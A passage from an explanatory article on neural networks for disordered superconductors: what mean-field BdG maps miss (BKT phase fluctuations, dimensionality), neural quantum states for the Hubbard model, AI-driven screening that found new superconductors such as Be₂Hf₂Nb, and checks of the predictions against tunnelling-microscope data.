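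Researchers could measure the mean-field error separately by running a few quantum Monte Carlo simulations, on samples close in size to the training ones, to see how far the BdG solutions are from the exact answer. For most models of interacting electrons, these simulations become impractical at low temperature because positive and negative contributions almost cancel. The attractive Hubbard model doesn't have this problem if there are equal numbers of up and down spins, even when the site energies are random.

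### What mean-field theory misses in two dimensions

Without a magnetic field, the self-consistency loop can make every Δ_i real, so a network can be trained on its solutions without any examples of phase fluctuations. In a real film, phases fluctuate even at absolute zero, as in the phase model that Ghosal and colleagues added to their calculation, and heat makes them fluctuate more.

In two dimensions, heat prevents perfect alignment over long distances at any temperature above zero. At low temperature, the alignment fades slowly with distance. The average of cos(θ_i − θ_j) for two sites r apart falls roughly as r^(−η), where η = T/(2πD), D is the stiffness, and T is the temperature in units of energy.

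At higher temperature, vortices destroy this slow decay. A vortex is a point around which the phase makes a full turn, and heat can create vortices without any outside magnetic field. At a distance r from the centre, the phase changes by 1/r per site. Adding up the energy ½D/r² over a sample L sites wide gives about πD ln L. But the vortex can sit at any of about L² positions, which gives it an entropy of 2 ln L. Its free energy, the energy minus the temperature times the entropy, is

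F = (πD − 2T) ln L

When T is below πD/2, F is positive, and vortices occur only in tightly bound pairs whose two members turn in opposite directions. Above that temperature, F is negative, and single vortices spread through the film. A current pushes them sideways, and their motion makes the phases drift. The drift produces a voltage, so the film has resistance even though its electrons are still paired. Physicists call this change the Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless (BKT) transition.

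A rough estimate shows how much it matters. Let the mean-field stiffness fall in a straight line from D_0 at zero temperature to zero at the mean-field critical temperature T_c. Setting T equal to πD/2 gives

T_BKT = T_c / (1 + 2T_c/(πD_0))

If the stiffness D_0 is 10T_c, the film has zero resistance only below 94% of T_c, and mean-field theory is nearly right. Strong disorder cut the stiffness roughly a hundredfold in calculations by Ghosal and colleagues. A reduction of that size, to D_0 = 0.1T_c, would lower the transition to 14% of T_c. At half of T_c, a BdG map of this film would still show pairing, but the film would have resistance.

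The problem is hard to see in small samples. At the BKT transition η is 1/4, so the average cosine falls to about 0.54 of its nearest-neighbour value over 12 sites, the greatest separation along one axis of a 24×24 sample. Over 50 sites, the equivalent limit for a 100×100 sample, it falls to 0.38, so even the larger sample would look fairly well aligned.

According to www1.ru, the researchers also expect the network to simplify the modelling of quantum transitions, which are changes of state at zero temperature. But for the superconductor–insulator transition, a network trained on BdG solutions would still need a separate model of the phases.

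### From two dimensions to three

In *Exploring disorder correlations in superconducting systems*, Neverov's group acknowledges that mean-field results are inaccurate for a strictly two-dimensional system because of fluctuations. The group still treats the results as a qualitative guide to three-dimensional materials, where fluctuations matter less.

The argument is reasonable for fluctuations. In three dimensions, a vortex is a line that must cross the whole sample or close into a ring, and its energy grows with its length. At low temperature, phases can stay aligned over any distance.

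The flat lattice is a poorer guide to how islands connect, because the extra dimension makes connection easier. Randomly placed superconducting patches need to fill only about 31% of a large cubic grid to form a path across it, compared with 59% of a square one. At 40%, they would form isolated islands in two dimensions but a continuous path in three. The extra dimension also affects localization. In the standard theory of electrons that don't interact, ordinary disorder of any strength eventually localizes every wave in two dimensions, while in three dimensions some waves stay extended until the disorder passes a threshold.

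Two-dimensional maps are more useful for local questions, such as how pairing responds to a cluster of impurities, than for finding how much disorder stops a thick sample from superconducting. The group's argument does not cover very thin films. When a film is thinner than its coherence length, the phase varies only along the film, so the two-dimensional fluctuations are real.

### A neural network that goes beyond mean-field theory

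Neural networks can also help calculate what mean-field theory leaves out. *Superconductivity in the two-dimensional Hubbard model revealed by neural quantum states* (Roth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a network to represent the quantum state of all the electrons together. The network takes a list of the sites that electrons occupy and outputs a number whose square gives the relative probability of that arrangement. It needs no solved examples, because training adjusts it to lower the energy of the state, which the researchers estimate by random sampling.

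The calculation starts from a Pfaffian, a formula that can represent any mean-field (BdG) solution, and the network then corrects it for each arrangement of electrons. The MIPT network instead aims to predict the mean-field solution itself.

Roth and colleagues studied the repulsive Hubbard model, in which two electrons on the same site raise the energy by U. It is a common starting point for theories of the cuprates. Mean-field theory never finds pairing in this model, so they had to add an artificial pairing term to obtain a superconducting starting state. They ran the calculation from several starting states because the competing phases have almost the same energy.

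A cluster of 256 sites, with U = 8t and seven electrons for every eight sites, had stripes of varying electron density that repeated every eight sites, and little or no superconductivity. Allowing electrons to hop diagonally as well, with a strength of −0.3t, halved the spacing of the stripes and produced superconductivity. The correlation between distant pairs levelled off near 0.0001. This is the square of the order parameter, which is therefore about 0.01. A cluster of 128 sites gave a similar value, which suggests that 256 sites were enough.

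With a weaker repulsion of 4t and five electrons for every six sites, Roth and colleagues found evidence of uniform superconductivity even without diagonal hopping. The pairs were so loosely bound that cluster size affected the results more strongly.

In the repulsive model, mean-field theory can miss superconductivity altogether. It does better in the attractive model, where it predicts pairing from the start and errs mainly in the strength of pairing and in phase coherence. We can't determine from the study how large those errors are for the MIPT network, but we can get an idea of how much computation it would take to avoid them. A 100×100 sample has 39 times as many sites as the larger cluster, and the clusters had no disorder. With disorder, the study's method would need a new or adjusted quantum state for every realization.

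### Could the network speed up the search for superconductors?

www1.ru reports that the researchers expect their technique to speed up the search for "new stable superconductors", but its ability to do so depends on what they are looking for.

In the group's earlier model, the user chooses the hopping, the strength of the attraction, the average number of electrons, the temperature and the site energies. Researchers can use a network trained on such calculations to compare different defects in the same material. It could help them find the concentration of impurities that gives the strongest pairing, or learn whether clustered impurities strengthen pairing more than scattered ones. If a prediction takes seconds, they can try thousands of arrangements.

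Choosing the best of so many arrangements tends to favor those whose critical temperature the network overestimates. If 1,000 arrangements all had the same true critical temperature, and the network's errors were random with a standard deviation of 5%, the highest prediction would be about 16% too high. Researchers would need to check the top candidates with a conventional solver before trying to make any of them.

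The network can't predict the pairing strength of a new compound, because the user sets the attraction, U, in the model. A rough guess isn't accurate enough, since in the earlier formula for weak attraction, with νU = 0.3, overestimating U by 10% raises the predicted critical temperature by 35%.

The word "stable" can also mislead. In an HSE University article about the group's two-band model, Alexei Vagov describes defects as a resource for "more stable superconductors that operate at higher temperatures". He is referring to the stability of the superconductivity. Chemists call a compound stable if it doesn't decompose or change into another structure. The group's lattice model assumes the crystal exists, so it can't show whether a proposed compound would be stable in this sense.

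### Networks that screen compounds

Other networks address the questions that this model leaves open. *Developing a Complete AI-Accelerated Workflow for Superconductor Discovery* presents BEE-NET, which uses a material's crystal structure to predict how strongly electrons interact with the crystal's vibrations at different frequencies. In a conventional superconductor, this interaction makes electrons attract each other, and a standard formula converts it into a critical temperature. The researchers trained and tested BEE-NET on 7,000 materials for which others had already calculated the interaction from quantum mechanics. The most accurate version predicted critical temperatures with an average error of 0.87 K relative to those calculations.

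The search began with more than 1.3 million candidates, most of them made by swapping elements in known crystals for neighbouring elements in the periodic table. Fast neural networks removed materials that were unlikely to be metals, to be stable or to superconduct above 5 K. Quantum-mechanical calculations then tested the rest. Only 866 materials needed the most computationally demanding calculation, and 741 of them passed.

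The team made two of the compounds. Both superconducted, though at lower temperatures than predicted:

| Compound | First calculation | Refined calculation | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be₂Hf₂Nb | 14.9 K | 9.3 K | 3.18 K |
| Be₂HfNb₂ | 7.5 K | 5.1 K | 4.24 K |

The refined calculation used a finer numerical grid and a value for the repulsion between electrons that gave the right critical temperature for a related compound, Be₂Nb₃. Even so, its predicted critical temperature for Be₂Hf₂Nb was 6 K too high, an error about seven times BEE-NET's average. The compound predicted to be the better superconductor also turned out to be the worse one. More training data for BEE-NET would not have corrected these errors.

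Disorder may be part of the explanation. Hafnium and niobium atoms are similar in size and can swap positions in the crystal, and electrical measurements indicated that the samples were highly disordered. The researchers calculated critical temperatures for several disordered arrangements of Be₂Hf₂Nb, and the lowest, 4.2 K, was still above the measured value. Researchers could use a BdG model to test whether such a sample breaks up into islands, but they would first need a pairing strength and realistic site energies for both metals.

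A second search in 2026 also led to laboratory tests. In *Finding One Superconductor Used to Take Years* (title translated from Russian), an article for the technology site SecurityLab, Alexander Antipov (2026) reports that researchers discovered superconductivity in YRu₃B₂ and LuRu₃B₂. They used machine learning to discard weak candidates and quantum-mechanical calculations to test the rest, then made the two compounds and confirmed that they superconduct. In both, the electrons form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons. Antipov's article supports the claim that the search found real superconductors, but it doesn't name the researchers or their paper and gives no critical temperatures, so it doesn't show how accurate the predictions were.

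Screening tools can account for disorder without mapping islands. *Learning Superconductivity from Ordered and Disordered Material Structures* describes one network that screens both kinds of crystal and another that proposes new structures. *Predicting superconducting temperatures with new hierarchical neural network AI model* reports an average error below 6% for 45 high-entropy alloys, in which several metals share the lattice at random. This error is measured against experiments, so it includes every source of error. But the model predicts only one temperature per alloy and doesn't show where the pairing is strong. The MIPT network would be more useful after such a search, when researchers have a promising compound and want to know which defects to avoid or add.

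### Testing the maps with a microscope

A scanning tunnelling microscope can test predictions about variation from place to place. It holds a sharp metal tip just above the surface and measures how the current changes with voltage. This reveals the local density of states, meaning how many electron states are available at each energy beneath the tip. The BdG equations give the same quantity for each spin:

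ρ_i(E) = Σ_n [ |u_n(i)|² δ(E − E_n) + |v_n(i)|² δ(E + E_n) ]

Each δ stands for a narrow peak. The u part describes adding an electron at site i, and the v part describes removing one.

The energy gap is the most obvious feature of a measured curve, but it does not determine Δ_i on its own. In the one-site example with U = 2, the peaks lie at energies of 1 and −1 whether ξ is 0.6 or 0.9, so the gap is the same, but Δ is 0.8 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. The peak heights do differ, with a ratio of 4 to 1 at ξ = 0.6 and 19 to 1 at ξ = 0.9. Researchers should therefore put the predicted Δ_i into the BdG matrix, calculate the whole curve at each site and compare it with the microscope data. A superconducting tip offers a more direct test because it can measure a current of Cooper pairs.

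Nobody knows the site energies of a real film, so researchers usually can't compare predictions with measurements site by site. They can instead compare statistics, such as the spread of gap values and the distance over which the values stay similar. Large samples help because they are comparable in width to many microscope images. With sites a third of a nanometre apart, a 100×100 sample is about 33 nanometres wide, while a 24×24 sample is only 8 nanometres wide.

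Existing microscope measurements provide one check on the predictions. In strongly disordered films near the superconductor–insulator transition, the gap survives while the coherence peaks, the tall peaks at its edges, disappear. The calculations in *Exploring disorder correlations in superconducting systems* show a similar pattern. The peaks were weakest when the defects were uncorrelated, although the gap was then about 80% larger than with strongly correlated defects. It would be useful to test whether the MIPT network's predicted maps lead to the same behaviour.

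Networks can also work in the opposite direction, inferring superconducting properties from an image. On simulated images of niobium diselenide, the network that Hložný and colleagues built identified between 86% and 98% of examples correctly, depending on the type of pairing. Most types had about 40 test images, so 98% corresponds to roughly one mistake. Two of the six pairing types produced indistinguishable images, so the team merged them. The network's estimates of the superconducting gap were off by about 0.01 millielectronvolts on average.

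The team added noise to imitate a real microscope. Accuracy stayed above 85% when random noise in individual pixels was about 60% as strong as the image's own variation. Slowly varying noise, which resembles instrument drift, did more damage. The estimate of the gap hardly changed, but errors in the angle that describes a mixture of pairing types grew up to eightfold at the highest noise level.

Real images may also contain states that the simulations left out. Noronha, Canabarro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting topological invariants and unconventional superconducting pairing from density of states*, trained a network on calculated densities of states to predict the Bott index, an integer related to the number of conducting channels along a sample's edge. After training only on samples without disorder, the network reproduced the average behaviour of disordered samples surprisingly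 well. But it could never return an index of 1, which occurs in some disordered samples, because the training set had no examples of it. Adding disordered samples to the training set raised the accuracy above 99.5%, except near the transitions between states. Noronha and colleagues also gave the order parameter the same value at every site, so their simulated images contain no superconducting islands. A network trained on these images would have to be retrained before it could look for islands in a real film.
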